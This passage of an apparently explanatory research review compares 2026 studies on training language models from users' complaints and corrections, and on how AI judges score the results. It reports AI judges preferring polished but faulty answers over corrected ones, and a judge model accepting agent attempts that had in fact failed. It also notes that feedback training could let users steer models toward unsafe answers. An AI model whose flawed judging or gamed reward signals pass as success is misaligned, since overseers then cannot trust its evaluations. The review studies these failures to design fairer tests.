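Using the complaints helped in three of the four MT-Bench tests and hurt in all four WildBench tests, once by almost 20 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests. A model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

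The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues also gained little from unfiltered feedback, and they found that DPO, which also uses the rejected answer, worked better than supervised fine-tuning.

Another of Liu and colleagues' results raises doubts about the judge. Before training anything, they used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new answer. Given only the user's request, the model scored the answer written with the complaint higher 19% of the time on LMSYS and 9% on WildChat. When it was also given the complaint, these figures rose to 48% and 44%, still less than half. The answers were the same in both tests, so most of the apparent inferiority of those written with the complaint came from leaving the complaint out of the judge's input.

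### Planting mistakes in good answers

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that feedback looks unhelpful only because AI judges fail to detect its benefits. They have a stake in the question because their earlier work on detecting feedback proposed a way of training on praise and complaints, and Liu and colleagues, who built on that work, found that such training could make models worse.

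It is often hard to know whether a real user's complaint is right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore took o3's answers to 500 difficult requests and had Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of each, 2,000 in total. One version reversed cause and effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number for another, and one reversed a piece of logic. For example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts might lose its condition and delete every account. Annotators checked 64 of the faulty answers and agreed that 92% were wrong.

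Gemini also wrote a short message explaining how to fix each answer, in the style of a hurried user. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the faulty answers with and without this message. The researchers did the same with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the feedback and checked whether each revision had dealt with it.

| Mistakes and model revising | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
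|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 | 11% |
| Planted, Qwen | 49.2% | 80.8% | 31.6 | 64% |
| Real complaints, Gemini | 70% | 89% | 19 | 27% |
| Real complaints, Qwen | 26% | 53% | 27 | 104% |

The paper summarizes these gains as "9%-32%" and "16%-27%", but they are differences in percentage points. The second range should start at 19, based on the paper's reported rates. Another passage gives lower rates for Qwen on the planted mistakes (42.7% and 77.9%), though the gap is similar.

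The results for planted mistakes are more reliable, because the checker agreed well with human annotators on those (a kappa of 0.81) but much less on real complaints (0.24). For real complaints, the checker also assessed only whether the revision did what the user wanted. That gives an advantage to a model that was given the complaint, even if the complaint was mistaken.

Less informative feedback helped too. Saying only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, raised Qwen's success rate on planted mistakes by about 10 points.

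### When the judge prefers the faulty answer

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each pair of revisions without seeing the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, so the judge should have preferred that revision.

| Mistakes and model revising | Pairs | Judge chose the fixed answer | Judge chose the other | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
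| Planted, Gemini | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted, Qwen | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real complaints, Qwen | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge could detect the planted mistakes. When the mistake was the only real difference between o3's original answer and the faulty copy, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. It did much worse when the answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes to tone and formatting, and the judge seems to have favored these changes enough to overlook the error.

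The researchers tried to give the corrected answers the same polish. They had Gemini revise an answer once without feedback and once with it, then compared the result with an answer it had revised twice without feedback. In the 123 cases where only the answer revised with feedback had fixed the mistake, the judge chose that answer 34% of the time.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that models are bad at judging problems they cannot solve. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions. Gemini was right 87.7% of the time on mistakes it could fix without help, and 72.2% of the time on those it had fixed only with feedback. The gap could also arise if some mistakes are harder to notice, whatever the judge is asked to do.

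The failure also depends on the models involved. In a smaller test with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the fixed answer 95.2% of the time. Other research is divided on the cause. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that AI judges miss faulty methods on science problems that are too hard for them. But *Cliff* (2026) found that models weaker at solving mathematics problems could still reliably locate the first mistake in a solution. Those models were told to look for a mistake, while a judge choosing the better of two answers may never check for one.

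### How a judge could reverse the result

An AI judge that doesn't know what the user wanted is itself a third party. If researchers use one to compare a model trained on users' corrections with a model trained on third-party ratings, it may favour the model trained on ratings even when the one trained on corrections is better.

Suppose one model learns from users' corrections and another from third-party ratings. On 20% of requests, only the first model avoids a problem that matters to the user, and on the rest the two are equally good. A judge who knows what each user needs would prefer the first model 60% of the time (all of the 20%, plus half of the 80%). But with a judge who recognizes the better answer in only 35% of the cases where the two differ, which is about the rate for Gemini's revisions after real complaints, excluding ties, the first model would win only 47% of the time and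 appear worse.

The second model would have a further advantage if its ratings came from an AI model with tastes like the judge's.

Jin and colleagues' filter could have the same weakness. The reward model wasn't given the user's next message, so it may have discarded good corrections whose value was clear only from that message. The o3 judge wasn't given the message either, so some of the large benefit from filtering may reflect preferences that the reward model and o3 shared. The researchers did not test this.

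The bias explains Liu and colleagues' reward-model comparison better than it explains their WildBench scores. The models in the WildBench test were answering new requests, so there was no complaint for the judge to miss. GPT-4 could still have overlooked improvements in accuracy. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, it would do so more often on harder questions, which would fit the gains on MT-Bench and losses on WildBench. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, and a 20-point loss could also mean that training on complaints made the models worse.

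### Learning from replies without a judge

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained on users' replies without a reward model or filtered rewrites. Their method looks at each token of an answer and asks how its probability would change if the model had known what the user would say next. For token i of answer y to prompt x, followed by the user's message o, the training signal is

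log( p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) )

Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", receives a full sentence and complains. With the complaint in its context, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so their signal is negative and training makes the model less likely to produce them. If the user's next message is unrelated, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

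The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for containing feedback. Some tests did not need an AI judge. Scores rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, and changed by −0.1 to +0.8 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. These small changes suggest that learning from replies need not harm a model, but neither benchmark measures whether users get what they personally wanted. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't tell a helpful correction from a user's attempt to steer the model towards misleading or unsafe answers.

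### What a fair test would need

A direct test would train two copies of the same model by the same method, on the same prompts and with the same number of judgements, and vary only who supplied the judgements. Liu and colleagues and Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead compared feedback with no feedback. Jin and colleagues included a reward model that knew nothing about the user, but they used a different training method for it than for the rewrites.

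The people who wrote the prompts should then compare the two models' answers to new requests without knowing which model wrote each answer. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points, so a 55% win rate would be only just distinguishable from a draw.

If asking users about every answer is too expensive, an AI judge could score the rest, provided it had a description of what the user needed. Showing the judge a complaint that a model has already used would make the test circular. Instead, users could write down their needs before seeing any answer, and the researchers could give these notes to the judge but not to the models. They would also need to compare the judge's scores with users' own choices separately for each model, since a judge can be accurate on average and still miss improvements that only one model makes.

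The test should include needs peculiar to one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% of real complaints that seemed relevant to anyone asking the same question. Their rule would exclude a complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan. That makes sense when training one model for everybody, but outside raters are least able to anticipate this kind of complaint. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose using both kinds of complaint. They train one part of the model on corrections that any good answer would need, and a second part to decide when an optional preference applies.

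Users' verdicts are not enough when users can't see whether the model succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small AI agents work on tasks by day and train overnight on the attempts a judge accepted. In one set of customer-service tasks, the simulated customers saw only the conversation, not the company's records. A separate model read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

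Kongsilp measured progress by whether the agent completed new tasks. Customers' politeness and a judge's preference for good formatting could not distort this measure. Many chatbot requests have no clear outcome of this kind, but researchers can still check some parts of an answer, such as the dose of a medicine.
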